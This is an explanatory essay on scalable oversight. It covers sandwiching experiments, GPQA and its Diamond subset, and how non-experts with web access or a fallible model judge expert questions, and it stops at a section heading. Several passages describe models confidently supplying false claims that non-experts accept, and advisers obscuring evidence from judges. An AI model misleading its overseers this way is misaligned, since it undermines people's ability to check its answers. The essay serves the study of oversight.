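# Missing Facts or Missing Reasoning: What Studies of Non-Experts Judging Expert Questions Show

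## Two reasons an evaluator can fail, and how an experiment could tell them apart

People often ask an AI system questions they cannot answer themselves. The person who then decides whether to accept the answer, the evaluator, may lack the training to check it properly. A patient who asks a chatbot about a drug interaction is one such evaluator. Another is a paid rater whose scores a company uses to train its next model. If the rater cannot tell a sound proof from one that only looks sound, training will reward both.

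Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight, though the term's meaning has shifted a little. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Dario Amodei and colleagues used it in 2016 for the problem of training a model to do what its developers intend with only a limited amount of human oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defined it as the problem of overseeing AI systems that may be better than their human supervisors at most of what a task demands. The later definition shifts the focus from supervisors' limited time to their limited ability. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) concludes from this that an oversight method has to stay reliable even when the overseer cannot reproduce the reasoning under review.

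Proposed methods include giving the overseer more computing power and having two strong models argue against each other, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cautions that these might not scale to superhuman systems. *Comprehension Audits* reports no documented case of a frontier laboratory using such protocols in production, so evidence about how evaluators perform comes mostly from experiments.

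An evaluator in those experiments can fail because she lacks a piece of information, or because she has the information and cannot work out what follows from it. Better retrieval and honest citations should help a lot if the main problem is missing information, but if the problem is reasoning, she would still fail even if the model cited every claim perfectly.

### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra proposed the usual experimental set-up in 2021 in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. Her example was GPT-3, then a leading language model. It had been trained on a great deal of text about symptoms and remedies, so it could plausibly give better health advice than strangers on Reddit, but by default it tended to continue a prompt as a random internet user would. The problem was how people with less medical information than the model could get its best advice and know that they had got it.

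Cotra suggested studying this by choosing a task at which the model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another, then looking for ways to help the weaker group reproduce the stronger group's judgements. She called this "sandwiching". Her sample projects included people who cannot code supervising a coding model, people who know very little economics or physics supervising long answers in those fields, and people fluent in only one of two languages supervising a translator, perhaps with the help of a dictionary.

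Bowman and colleagues turned the proposal into a protocol with three roles:

- The non-experts understand what the task is and make an honest effort at it, but they are "missing some crucial skills or knowledge" and cannot reliably do the task or check the model unaided.
- The model has most or all of what the task takes, but does not apply it reliably when someone simply asks.
- The experts can judge the result reliably. Their evaluation sets the upper bound on how good supervision could be.

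The non-experts work with the model, without any help from experts, until they are convinced that it performs well. Only then do the experts check whether the non-experts were right. Bowman and colleagues also rule out existing written materials, so the participants in their medical example may not consult the medical literature. These restrictions are needed because the experiment stands in for a future in which no human is better than the model, and a method that relied on expert help would not work then. They would be counterproductive if the aim were a good answer today. The experts' final check catches mistakes that would otherwise be discovered through their consequences.

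The roles have changed little since. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) had non-expert users (simulated in most of the runs) steer a model towards a requirements document for a website, and the expert's role was again to judge the finished document. They add the complication that a supervisor may be weak through lack of time and mental effort as well as lack of expertise.

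The sandwiching protocol groups the two causes together in the phrase "skills or knowledge". It measures whether a method brings non-experts closer to the expert standard, which it can do without anyone knowing what they lacked. Some of the likely aids Cotra lists would supply facts, such as models that explain technical terms or that fetch and summarise papers. Others would mostly help with reasoning, such as splitting a problem among many people or getting the model to explain itself in simpler terms. Her translation project suggests how different missing facts and missing reasoning can be, since a person can look up every word of a French sentence in a dictionary and still not know whether the English translation is good.

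### A missing fact and missing reasoning

The clearest way to define the two causes of a wrong verdict is by what would correct it. An evaluator is missing a fact if she would reach the correct verdict once somebody told her a relevant piece of information. She is missing reasoning if she would still be wrong with every relevant fact, but would reach the correct verdict once somebody set out the inference in steps she could check.

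A question from introductory chemistry makes this concrete. Which freezes at the lower temperature: water with 0.10 mol/kg of glucose, or water with 0.06 mol/kg of calcium chloride? (A mole is a fixed, very large number of units, so these figures count units of each substance per kilogram of water.) Dissolved particles lower the freezing point of water, and what matters is how many there are. OpenStax's *Colligative Properties*, a chapter of a free online textbook, gives the rule as

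$$\Delta T_f = K_f \, m$$

where $\Delta T_f$ is the drop in freezing point, $K_f$ is 1.86 °C per mol/kg for water, and $m$ is the concentration, which has to count every dissolved particle. Glucose dissolves whole, so $m$ is 0.10. Each unit of calcium chloride splits into one calcium ion and two chloride ions, so $m$ is 3 × 0.06 = 0.18. The drops come to about 0.19 °C for the glucose and 0.33 °C for the salt, and the calcium chloride solution freezes lower. Real ions attract one another and behave as slightly fewer particles: CSU East Bay's *The van't Hoff Factor*, a university course page, lists a measured count of 2.7 per unit in place of 3. That makes $m$ about 0.16, and the answer stands.

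Suppose a model answers "calcium chloride" and two evaluators, Ruth and Tom, have to accept or reject the answer. Both know that the freezing point depends on the number of dissolved particles. Ruth does not know that calcium chloride splits into ions, so she compares 0.06 with 0.10, concludes that the glucose solution must freeze lower, and rejects the answer. Tom knows that it splits into three ions and would say so if asked, but he does not multiply 0.06 by three. He makes the same comparison as Ruth and also rejects the answer, so an experimenter who records only verdicts sees no difference between them.

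The difference appears when the experimenter changes what the evaluators have to work with.

| What the evaluator gets | Missing fact (Ruth) | Missing reasoning (Tom) |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | Helps if she looks for the right thing and recognises it | Little help, unless he finds a similar problem already solved |
| More time, nothing else | Little or no help; she repeats the same comparison | May help, if the inference is within his reach |
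| The fact: "calcium chloride splits into three ions" | Closes the gap | No change; he knew it already |
| A worked argument: "three ions each, so 3 × 0.06 = 0.18, which is more than 0.10" | Closes the gap, if she believes the claim about ions | Closes the gap |

The supplied fact separates Ruth from Tom best. A worked argument helps both of them, because the argument contains the fact, so an experiment that offers only worked arguments cannot say which cause it has cured. One can take the fact out and leave the method: "multiply each concentration by the number of particles per unit, then compare." Tom now gets 0.18. Ruth multiplies by one and stays where she was. This is the reason for crossing the two aids in a single experiment, so that some evaluators get the facts, some the reasoning, some both and some neither. (Handing over facts that an expert has picked out breaks the rules of sandwiching,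 but the purpose here is to find the cause of a failure, and a method of oversight can come later.)

The definition's condition that the evaluator has "every relevant fact" can be hard to meet. Suppose the calcium chloride were replaced with 0.06 mol/kg of magnesium sulphate, which splits into two ions. An evaluator who is told this and reasons correctly gets 0.12, more than the 0.10 for glucose, and picks the salt. But the salt's ions carry double charges and attract each other strongly, so the measured count that CSU East Bay lists is only 1.3. The salt therefore contributes about 0.08, and the glucose solution freezes lower. An experimenter who had supplied only the "two ions" fact might well blame the evaluator's reasoning, when the evaluator was actually missing another fact. Failure after a fact is supplied therefore points to missing reasoning only to the extent that the experimenter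 has identified every relevant fact, which is easy enough for a textbook exercise but much harder for a research question.

Experts also remember conclusions they once reasoned out, so a chemist may already know that a little calcium chloride has more effect than a somewhat larger amount of sugar. The line between a missing fact and missing reasoning therefore depends on the person as well as the question.

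### Why web search is an impure test

A person needs some knowledge of a subject before a web search can add to it. So if people fail even when they can search the web, missing facts may still be the reason.

Ruth does not suspect that the salt splits, so she has no reason to look up whether it does, and she is unlikely to search for "van't Hoff factor", the chemists' name for the particle count. Suppose she finds the OpenStax chapter anyway. Its passage on freezing describes the drop as proportional to "the molal concentration of the solute". If she puts 0.06 into the formula, she gets 0.11 °C for the salt against 0.19 °C for the glucose, so she keeps her wrong answer and now has a calculation that seems to support it. A later passage on de-icing roads mentions that salts such as calcium chloride yield three particles per unit. This could correct her mistake, but she would have to see that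 it applies to her question.

Studies of search behaviour are consistent with this. *Characterizing the Influence of Domain Expertise on Web Search Behavior* (White, Dumais and Teevan, 2009) analysed search logs in medicine, finance, law and computer science. It reports that experts search differently from people with little knowledge of the field, and cites earlier research in which experts were also more successful at finding what they wanted. A smaller log study, *How Medical Expertise Influences Web Search Interaction* (2008), found some of the difference in the words people type and the sites they visit, and Ruth would go wrong in choosing both. We cannot tell from logs whether knowledge caused the experts' success, since they may also be more motivated or more practised.

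Searching can even make people's judgments worse. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online Searches to Evaluate Misinformation Can Increase its Perceived Veracity*, found that searching online to check false news stories could raise people's belief in them by around 20 percent, with the effect concentrated among people whose searches returned lower-quality information. News stories are very different from questions about freezing points, so we shouldn't assume the 20 percent figure applies to both. The mechanism seems likely to apply, though, because people who can't judge a claim will often struggle to judge the pages about it.

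Search access can also help an evaluator whose problem is reasoning. The web contains many solved exercises, and Tom might find one that multiplies concentrations by ion counts and copy the method. His score would then rise even though he lacked no facts. Giving evaluators extra time along with web access makes the results even harder to interpret, because they can use that time to search as well as to think.

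### Trust, and poor use of the model

A third group of causes has little to do with what the evaluator knows or can infer. Suppose this time that the model answers "glucose, because its concentration is higher". Ines knows about the three ions and would have multiplied correctly on paper, but she accepts the answer because it sounds sensible. In the data she looks just like Tom, who had the facts and still gave the wrong verdict. Or suppose that the evaluator can chat with the model but asks only which solution freezes lower. The model would have explained about the ions if she had asked how each substance dissolves. Because she didn't, she looks like Ruth in the data.

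Misplaced trust and missing knowledge are hard to distinguish. Bowman and colleagues, who ran the first sandwiching experiment, sometimes saw participants accept false claims that the model made confidently and plausibly. They attributed this to the participants' limited knowledge of the field and limited ability to check facts. If they are right, misplaced trust results partly from missing knowledge. The extreme case is deferral, in which an evaluator adopts the model's answer because she has none of her own. Ines is different because she had the means to reach an answer but used the model's instead.

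The problem also arises with questions that don't need an expert. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying AI agents in companies, names over-reliance as a central failure of human review and cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which combinations of humans and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. That average doesn't by itself establish over-reliance, because a pair will also do worse than the model alone if the human keeps overruling correct answers, as both Ruth and Tom did.

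The evaluator is not always at fault. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) discusses experiments on "consultancy", in which an adviser argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. When the advisers were human, many of the judges' errors arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence, so the judges were in a sense missing facts, but only because someone had hidden them. The same paper distinguishes how often a check lets a false claim through from how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. The second kind of error can be a slip by someone who has the necessary facts and reasoning ability. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* adds that even truthful evidence can mislead through its framing.

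An experimenter can catch some of this by asking for the evaluator's own answer before showing her the model's. If Ines writes "calcium chloride" and then switches to "glucose", neither a missing fact nor missing reasoning explains the switch. Transcripts help detect poor use of the model, since they record whether the evaluator asked about the ions.

### Allowing for guesses

Raw accuracies from different experiments are not comparable when the number of options differs. A coin flip gets the freezing-point question right half the time, while a random choice among four options succeeds only a quarter of the time. A chance-corrected score puts them on one scale, on which guessing scores 0 and perfection scores 1:

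$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}}$$

Participants without the model correctly answered 57.2% of the four-option exam questions that Bowman and colleagues used. Corrected for guessing, their score is (0.572 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) ≈ 0.43. The same 57.2% on two-option questions would give a corrected score of only about 0.14.

The score can also fall below 0. On a batch of questions like the one about calcium chloride, Ruth and Tom would pick the wrong solution every time and score −1, while someone who knew no chemistry and guessed would score about 0. A group average near 0 could therefore mean that everyone is guessing, or that some know the answer while others hold a firm misconception.

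## Non-experts with the web and no model: questions that searching does not answer

In 2023, David Rein and colleagues released GPQA ("Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A"), a set of exam questions. The questions are meant to be Google-proof, which means that skilled people trained in another subject usually get them wrong, even with ample time and free use of the web.

The people who took the test had to find the answers themselves, with no AI answer to judge. This is harder than checking an answer, but it rules out trust in a model and poor use of a model as causes of their errors. The main remaining explanations are missing facts and missing reasoning. The published results narrow the possibilities but don't establish that reasoning was the problem, even though participants could look up any fact they liked.

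### The questions and the people who answered them

Domain experts wrote the 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026). *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) notes that the writers designed the wrong options to look plausible to non-experts, so a person who reasons badly will often be drawn to one particular wrong answer.

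Two experts who held or were pursuing a PhD in the question's field then answered each question independently, as did three non-experts. *GPQA is not a reasoning benchmark*, a critical essay in From the New World, describes the non-experts as PhD candidates in other fields who had an incentive to do well. They could use the web without restriction and spent more than 30 minutes on a question on average.

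The experts scored 65% and the non-experts 34%. Blind guessing would give 25%, so the chance-corrected scores are 0.53 and 0.12.

Published accounts also give the experts a higher score of 74%, but disagree about what it means. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* describes it as the score after discounting questions that the experts called flawed in retrospect. A passage from GPQA's creators, reproduced in From the New World, instead attributes the adjustment to mistakes the experts made because the questions were so difficult. The creators' account is probably more accurate. The difference matters because flawed questions would make the answer key unreliable, while experts' mistakes show only that the questions are hard. Either way, 74% becomes 0.65 after correcting for guessing.

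*Search-o1* (2025), a paper about a model that searches the web while it reasons, lists scores by field for the extended set, a larger pool of 546 questions. The chance-corrected scores are in brackets.

| Who answered | Physics questions | Chemistry questions | Biology questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicists | 57.9% (0.44) | 31.6% (0.09) | 42.0% (0.23) |
| Chemists | 34.5% (0.13) | 72.6% (0.63) | 45.6% (0.27) |
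| Biologists | 30.4% (0.07) | 28.8% (0.05) | 68.9% (0.59) |

The simple averages are 66.5% for people in their own field and 35.5% for people outside it. These are so close to 65% and 34% that the table probably reflects the same testing, though *Search-o1* gives no details on how much people used the web. Outsiders did clearly better on biology than on the other two subjects. Biology questions may depend more on facts that a person can look up, or physicists may remember more biology than biologists remember physics.

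A corrected score of 0.12 looks as if it means that the non-experts worked out about one answer in eight and guessed the rest. That holds only if they guessed evenly among the options, which the question writers tried to prevent. Suppose the non-experts work out a share $k$ of the questions, fall for a tempting wrong option on a share $m$, and guess blindly on the remainder. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = k + \frac{1 - k - m}{4}$$

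and an accuracy of 0.34 gives $k = 0.12 + m/3$. If tempting options caught them on 30% of the questions, they must have worked out 22%. The web could have helped people on some questions and misled them on others, and the average would show only the difference between the two effects.

### The Diamond subset and its selection effect

The 65% and 34% figures are for the full pool of 448 questions, but most recent results concern GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198. To make Diamond, the researchers kept the questions that both experts answered correctly and most of the non-experts got wrong. According to *GPQA Diamond*, a results page from Vals AI, an organisation that tests AI models, this meant that at most one of the three non-experts answered correctly.

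This rule lowers the non-experts' score on the questions it keeps, even if those questions are no harder than the others. Suppose three people guess blindly among four options. The chance that all three are wrong is (3/4)³ = 27/64. The chance that exactly one is right is 3 × (1/4) × (3/4)², which is also 27/64. The rule keeps these two kinds of question and drops the other 10/64, where two or three people guessed correctly. Nobody was right on half of the kept questions and one person in three was right on the other half, so the guessers score 1/6, or 16.7%, on what remains, compared with an expected 25% on the full set.

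The same calculation works for people who are better than chance. If each of the three has the same probability $p$ of answering any question correctly, their score on the kept questions is

$$\frac{p}{1 + 2p}$$

With $p = 0.34$ this comes to about 20%, which is below chance. The selection rule would produce that result by itself, but anyone who scored the original non-experts on Diamond alone could easily conclude that the web had made them do worse than guessing. A new person who guessed on Diamond would still average 25%.

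Some of the drop on Diamond would be genuine, because real questions vary in difficulty and the selection rule favours those that are hard for non-experts. A new group of non-experts would have to answer the Diamond questions to show how much. Selection also raises the experts' scores, because the two experts may have got some of the selected questions right by chance. The scores from the full pool are therefore better evidence about people, and a model's Diamond score is not directly comparable with them because the question sets differ.

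### Does failure with the web show that reasoning is missing?

Vals AI describes GPQA's questions as requiring "deep understanding and reasoning rather than fact recall or search". From the New World argues that GPQA instead measures very specific expertise in a field, and that calling it a reasoning benchmark is a mistake. Its evidence is that GPQA's creators established that the questions were Google-proof by checking that clever people from other fields could not answer them.

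From the New World is right that the method of selection can't show that non-experts lack reasoning. But expertise includes both knowing facts and being practised at drawing conclusions from them, so saying that non-experts lack "expertise" doesn't settle whether they lack facts or reasoning. A reader with a PhD in organic chemistry commented below the essay that most chemists with the same degree would probably have missed one question without writing out every form of the molecules involved. Doing that seems to require reasoning, but only someone who already knows a good deal of chemistry could start.

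The published accounts don't establish that the web barely helped, because they report the non-experts' score only with the web. That score, 34%, is nine points above the 25% expected from blind guessing, but the same people might not have scored 25% without the web. They might have scored 33%, in which case half an hour of searching added one point. Or tempting wrong options might have pulled them down to 15%, in which case searching added 19 points and still left them far behind the experts.

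Even if searching the web gave non-experts no measured benefit, there could be several explanations. The fact they need might not be online. It might be online, but they can't find it or don't recognise it when they do. Or they might find it but be unable to combine it with everything else the question requires. Only the last explanation is missing reasoning, and each one predicts something different.

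| Why the web did not help | What would favour this explanation |
|---|---|
| The fact is not online | An expert who knows exactly what to look for searches and finds nothing |
| The fact is online, but the non-expert cannot find or recognise it | Scores rise when an expert hands over the right page; search histories show that non-experts never opened it, or opened it and moved on |
| The non-expert finds the fact but cannot combine it with the rest | People's notes contain the right facts beside a wrong answer; extra facts change nothing, while worked steps raise the score |

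Ruth belongs in the middle row because she never suspected that calcium chloride splits into ions. Tom knew that but didn't multiply, so he belongs in the last row. Both would have counted as non-experts whom the web didn't help.

### What happens when a model gets the web

Researchers have tested AI models on the same questions with and without outside text, a comparison that is missing for people. The results are only suggestive about people, because a model has already been trained on a large amount of text and a search may help it in different ways. They are still the closest available evidence of how much looking things up helps with these questions.

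Lyu, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks*, gave a small language model, LLaMA 3.1 8B, passages from a collection of 380 billion words. For each question, their system retrieved the passages closest in meaning and placed them before the question. They had first removed passages that nearly reproduced a test question. Without these passages, the model was close to guessing in physics (26.7%) and chemistry (25.7%) and scored 47.4% in biology, so it was roughly comparable to the human non-experts.

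Passages from filtered web pages did not help, with scores of 26.7% in physics, 26.2% in chemistry and 46.2% in biology. Educational text from digitised PDFs, which Lyu and colleagues say is often absent from collections of web pages, raised physics to 35.3% and biology to 50.0% but left chemistry at 26.8%. With the whole collection and ten passages per question, physics reached 29.4% and chemistry 29.0%, while biology did not change.

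This weakly supports a mild version of the idea that the facts are not online, which is that the useful material is more often in textbooks than on ordinary web pages. The support is weak because 35.3% was the best physics result among twelve sources, and the best of twelve usually owes something to luck. The system also searched crudely, by looking for text that resembles the question, much as Ruth would have done. So the small gains could equally mean that the right passage was in the collection and the search missed it.

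*Search-o1* allows a second comparison, between search and reasoning. It tested two models of the same size on Diamond, the ordinary language model Qwen2.5-32B and the "reasoning" model QwQ-32B-Preview, which works through a long chain of steps before it answers. Each model answered unaided, then with the top ten search results for the question, and then while able to write its own search queries as it went.

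| Model | No search | Ten results supplied | Model writes its own queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B (ordinary) | 45.5% | 47.5% | 47.0% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview (reasoning) | 58.1% | 58.6% | 61.6% |

Adding a stage that reduces each page to what is relevant to the current line of reasoning raised the reasoning model's score to 63.6%. Its best gain from search was 5.5 points, or 11 of 198 questions. Without search, the two models were 12.6 points apart, or 25 questions. For these two models, better reasoning seems to have helped about twice as much as the web.

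That comparison does not fully separate reasoning from knowledge, because the training that made QwQ-32B-Preview reason at length may also have taught it facts. Both models had also already learned from text on the web. A person who has never studied chemistry can gain far more from a good page than a model trained on thousands of them.

In the table, the reasoning model answered six more questions correctly when it wrote its own queries than when it was given ten results, while the ordinary model answered one fewer. *Search-o1* concludes that ordinary models cannot use search effectively on complex problems. A difference of a few questions is weak evidence, but the idea makes sense because deciding what to search for takes reasoning. Some people who seem unable to find a fact may therefore be failing at reasoning before they reach the final calculation.

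The balance between reasoning and search may also differ by subject. The percentages imply that Diamond contains 86 physics questions, 93 chemistry questions and only 19 biology questions. In physics, the reasoning model answered 16 more questions correctly than the ordinary one, while search added at most two. In chemistry, the gains were six questions from reasoning and seven from search. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) similarly found that, on Diamond, reasoning models gained a lot from step-by-step solutions in physics but still lagged in chemistry and biology.

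The results on the larger, extended set of 546 questions don't support the idea that physics needs reasoning while chemistry needs facts as well. There, the full search system raised the same model's physics score by 7.0 points and its chemistry score by only 3.8. The overall gain from search was more consistent, at about six points on both sets.

These results suggest that the web contains some useful information for such questions. They also make it likely that reasoning is part of the difficulty. We don't know how much of the human non-experts' failure was due to reasoning, because nobody gave them the relevant facts and observed how they used them.

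### Models that have passed the experts

GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA Diamond when the benchmark came out, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 launch page for its flagship model, lists 96.0% for Astra and between 92.6% and 95.3% for five other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The page gives each model's best score across effort settings.

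Independent tests agree fairly well with developers' own scores on Diamond. Vals AI lists GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, at 95.20%, while OpenAI reports 94.6%. The highest score on Vals AI's list is 95.45%, for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Vals AI has stopped running new models on Diamond because scores have levelled off near the top. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had earlier compared developers' Diamond scores for eight models with its own runs and found no significant differences. Its margin of error was two or three points, so it could have missed a small exaggeration, and the newest model it checked was GPT-5.

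Astra's 96% and the experts' 65% are not directly comparable, because the first is for Diamond and the second is for the full pool. The extended set offers a fairer comparison, because people and models answered the same questions. The full *Search-o1* system beat physicists on physics (68.7% to 57.9%) and narrowly beat biologists on biology (69.5% to 68.9%), but it was far behind chemists on chemistry (40.7% to 72.6%). *Agentic Reasoning* (2025) reports that another system that uses search scored 75.2% on physics, 72.8% on biology and 53.1% on chemistry, still well below the chemists. The *Search-o1* system scored only 63.6% on Diamond, so models that now score 95% there have very probably overtaken the chemists too, though a direct comparison would be better evidence.

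A model this strong no longer fits the sandwiching design, in which experts decide which answers are correct. If the model is better than the experts, then when they disagree, the experts are more likely to be wrong. GPQA's answer key solves part of this problem, since the question's author and two other experts agreed on each Diamond answer. But the key covers only the final choice. If a model gives a long argument for the correct option, an expert weaker than the model still has to judge whether the argument is sound.

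Astra's accuracy also makes Diamond a poor test of evaluators. Someone who accepts every answer Astra gives will be right on 96% of the questions, far above what skilled non-experts managed on the full pool with half an hour of searching per question. Deferring becomes the best strategy, so a high score doesn't show whether the person can tell a good answer from a bad one. There are also only about eight wrong answers in 198 to catch. If a new oversight method lets evaluators spot half of them, accuracy rises from 96% to 98%, but that gain disappears if the same evaluators wrongly overrule just four of the 190 correct answers.

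### Faulty questions

Some of those eight answers may not be wrong. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, had 20 validators, 17 of them with a PhD in a relevant field, recheck the Diamond questions. The researchers marked seven of the 198 as unreliable because the validators disagreed with the question's author, and for several of the seven, one of the original GPQA validators had also expressed doubt. If all seven answer keys were wrong, someone who answered every question correctly would score 96.5%. Disagreement doesn't prove that a key is wrong, and OpenAI's page doesn't list the questions Astra missed, but differences between models at this level may have little to do with ability.

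*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* looked for faulty questions without asking experts. Item response theory, a statistical method from exam design, estimates each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability from the pattern of answers. A question is suspicious if weak models answer it almost at random while strong models agree on an option that the key marks as wrong. The audit flagged six of the 165 Diamond questions it covered.

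The same pattern could arise because a wrong option is plausible enough to mislead strong models, as the question writers intended. Diamond questions were also no more common among the flagged items than chance would predict. The audit flagged 874 of 19,164 questions from several benchmarks, and a random draw of that size would have included seven or eight from Diamond. The auditors treated the GPQA keys as correct for their main analysis because, like the evaluator, they lacked the training to settle the disputed questions reliably.

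### What the questions can still test

GPQA is still useful for studying evaluators if the experimenter controls how often the model is wrong, for example by using a weaker model. GPT-4o Mini scores 44% on Vals AI's version of GPQA Diamond, so an evaluator would have plenty of mistakes to find, and the model would probably be below the experts again. But the results would then describe oversight of a model that is years out of date.

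The other way is to plant the mistakes. Recchia and colleagues prepared two solutions for each of the 191 Diamond questions they considered reliable. One explains the correct answer in numbered steps, and the other argues for a wrong option, with an error at a known step. GPT-4 wrote the first drafts. Experts modified most of them, trying to make the errors subtle enough to deceive a non-expert who could look up formulas and definitions online and check the arithmetic with a calculator. An evaluator who sees one of these solutions can't succeed by deferring to it, however capable the best models become.

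Because the steps are numbered, researchers can also ask judges where the argument goes wrong. Recchia and colleagues point out that most experiments record only whether the judge reached the correct verdict, and a judge can reject a flawed solution for a bad reason, such as objecting to step two when the error is in step five. A judge's objections could also help show what she is missing. If she questions a true statement about how a substance behaves, she is probably missing a fact, but if she accepts every statement and overlooks an invalid inference between them, she is probably missing the reasoning.

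Web access is harder to restore because GPQA has been public since 2023, and someone who searches for a question today may find it, with its answer, on a page about AI benchmarks. Lyu and colleagues had to filter out near-copies before they could trust their results. Anyone measuring how much search helps people would need to do the same or write new questions.

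## Non-experts in conversation with a fallible model

Participants in Bowman and colleagues' sandwiching experiment could consult a model but not the web, the reverse of the conditions for people who took GPQA. People working with the model scored well above either people or the model alone.

How they managed it is less clear. The model may have supplied facts they lacked, or it may have led them through reasoning they couldn't do themselves. Or people may have answered the questions they knew and copied the model's answers to the rest, which would raise the score without anyone judging those answers.

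### Exam questions and stories

Bowman and colleagues used two sets of four-option questions. One, MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), collects exam questions for school pupils, undergraduates and professionals, many of which require specialised knowledge. The researchers expected the model to provide many facts that participants didn't know, but to be poor at combining them.

QuALITY tests reading comprehension on texts of about 5,000 words, most of them short stories. Any fluent, college-educated adult can answer its questions after reading the text, which takes 15 to 30 minutes. Participants had five minutes, so they could search the text but not read it all. The model had the whole text.

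The model was a language model with 52 billion parameters, trained to be a helpful assistant. Participants typed their own questions and could reset the conversation, which erased the model's earlier answers from its memory. The researchers wrote in the instructions that the assistant alone would get less than three quarters of the answers right, and that they hoped participants would reach 80% or 90%.

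Five people worked on each task, and the results cover four of them. Each person answered 100 questions with the model and then 100 different ones without it. Chance-corrected scores are in brackets.

| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% (0.43) | 48.6% (0.31) |
| Four people voting, no model | 66.0% (0.55) | 50.0% (0.33) |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% (0.43) | 59.2% (0.46) |
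| Model, best method | 65.6% (0.54) | 66.9% (0.56) |
| One person with the model | 75.4% (0.67) | 76.8% (0.69) |
| Four people with the model, voting | 78.0% (0.71) | 86.0% (0.81) |
| Experts (MMLU) or untimed readers (QuALITY) | 90.0% (0.87) | 93.5% (0.91) |

Confident answers counted for more in the votes. For the "best method", the model wrote out its reasoning 20 times, and a second model, trained to predict which responses people prefer, picked one version to base the answer on. The expert figure for MMLU is the benchmark creators' estimate of what a committee of specialists would score.

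A person using the model beat the model's best method by about ten points on both tasks. The samples are small, and the 75.4% figure has a standard error between two and four points, depending on how often the four people made the same mistakes. A ten-point lead is hard to explain by luck in the choice of questions, but with only four people per task, luck in the choice of people is harder to rule out.

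### Departures from full sandwiching

No experts took part. Bowman and colleagues scored the answers against the benchmarks' existing keys, which is inexpensive and works for multiple-choice questions but leaves the experts' final check untested.

Participants also saw the correct answer after each question. Bowman and colleagues wanted them to learn which ways of questioning the model worked, and acknowledged that a real overseer would get no such feedback. The questions varied too much for participants to learn much they could reuse, and accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the work. But participants could have learned early how much to trust the model, which would have helped on every later question.

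Bowman and colleagues excluded the fifth participant on each task for doing too well unaided, because sandwiching needs participants who lack something the model can provide. One scored 84% on MMLU and the other 89% on QuALITY, both better than the model's best score. Including them would have made the unaided averages about 63% on MMLU and 57% on QuALITY. The exclusions fit the design, but as Bowman and colleagues point out, they also removed the people the model was least likely to help.

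On QuALITY, the participants were non-experts only because of the clock. That makes it an unusually clean case of missing facts, since people who have time to read the text get nearly everything right. (The extra time also lets them think for longer, so it isn't perfectly clean.)

### Facts people could check and facts they had to take on trust

Participants could search a QuALITY story for the claims the model made about it. Several asked the model for quotations and searched for those. Even a paraphrase usually contained a name or an odd phrase that led them to the right paragraph.

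One published conversation is about what a space patrolman lost by spending a night in a pleasure palace. The participant asked for the excerpt that gave the answer, but the model produced a passage that hinted at a ruined love affair and a ruined career without explaining either. So the participant asked about the claims in the answer options one at a time. When asked whether the man had been mugged, the model replied that he had, then described a space battle. The participant also asked whether he had a girlfriend and whether he went into rehab, and chose the right option despite the reply about the space battle.

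On MMLU there was no text to search, so people could only compare the model's claims with what they already knew or with other things the model had told them. These checks could fail, as they did on a question about which leadership style got the most work out of people in a 1939 experiment. In three separate conversations, the participant asked about the experiment in general, whether laissez-faire leadership had produced the most work, and whether authoritarian leadership had. The model answered no to both styles and credited democratic or "participative" leadership. The participant chose "democratic", but the answer key had "authoritarian".

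This participant had cross-examined the model just as other participants recommended. The model's answers weren't fully consistent, since the last one ranked participative leadership above democratic leadership as well, but somebody who had never heard of the experiment had little reason to notice. The participant was missing a fact, the model supplied a false one, and the participant reasoned carefully from it to the wrong answer.

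Participants' confidence was consistent with this difference between the tasks. With the model's help, their average confidence on MMLU rose from 54% to 80%, above their 75.4% accuracy. On QuALITY it rose from 38% to 75%, very close to their 76.8% accuracy. High confidence didn't guarantee a correct answer on either task. On MMLU, the four participants' combined vote reached maximum confidence on 84 questions and was wrong on about 16 of them, out of 22 errors in all.

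The voting results support the same conclusion. Without the model, pooling four people's MMLU answers raised accuracy by 8.8 points, presumably because they knew different things. With the model, it added 2.6 points, as one would expect if they had all picked up the same mistakes from the model. On QuALITY, pooling the answers of people who had the model added 9.2 points, so their errors must have overlapped less. With 100 questions, these differences amount to a few answers, and Bowman and colleagues don't draw this conclusion.

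### What participants said they used the model for

The MMLU participants reported that they learned to trust the model's facts and to distrust its long chains of reasoning, especially its arithmetic. Many found it best to ask for definitions and specific facts before asking about the question as a whole, partly because this kept them from being talked into a wrong answer early on.

Participants also found it helpful to make the model reason in steps, which suggests they were not just missing facts. One participant got correct answers by having the model produce a formula and then work through the arithmetic one operation at a time, so that it supplied the reasoning in steps small enough to check.

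The transcripts don't settle it either. In one, the participant had to choose which of four legal terms describes a limit, set in a deed of sale, on what later buyers may build. The participant asked what each term meant and learned that a negative covenant is a promise not to do something. Those definitions were enough for someone who could reason from them. But the participant then asked the model which term applied, and it answered correctly. Perhaps the participant had already worked out the answer and wanted confirmation, or the definitions hadn't helped.

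### Longer conversations went with more wrong answers

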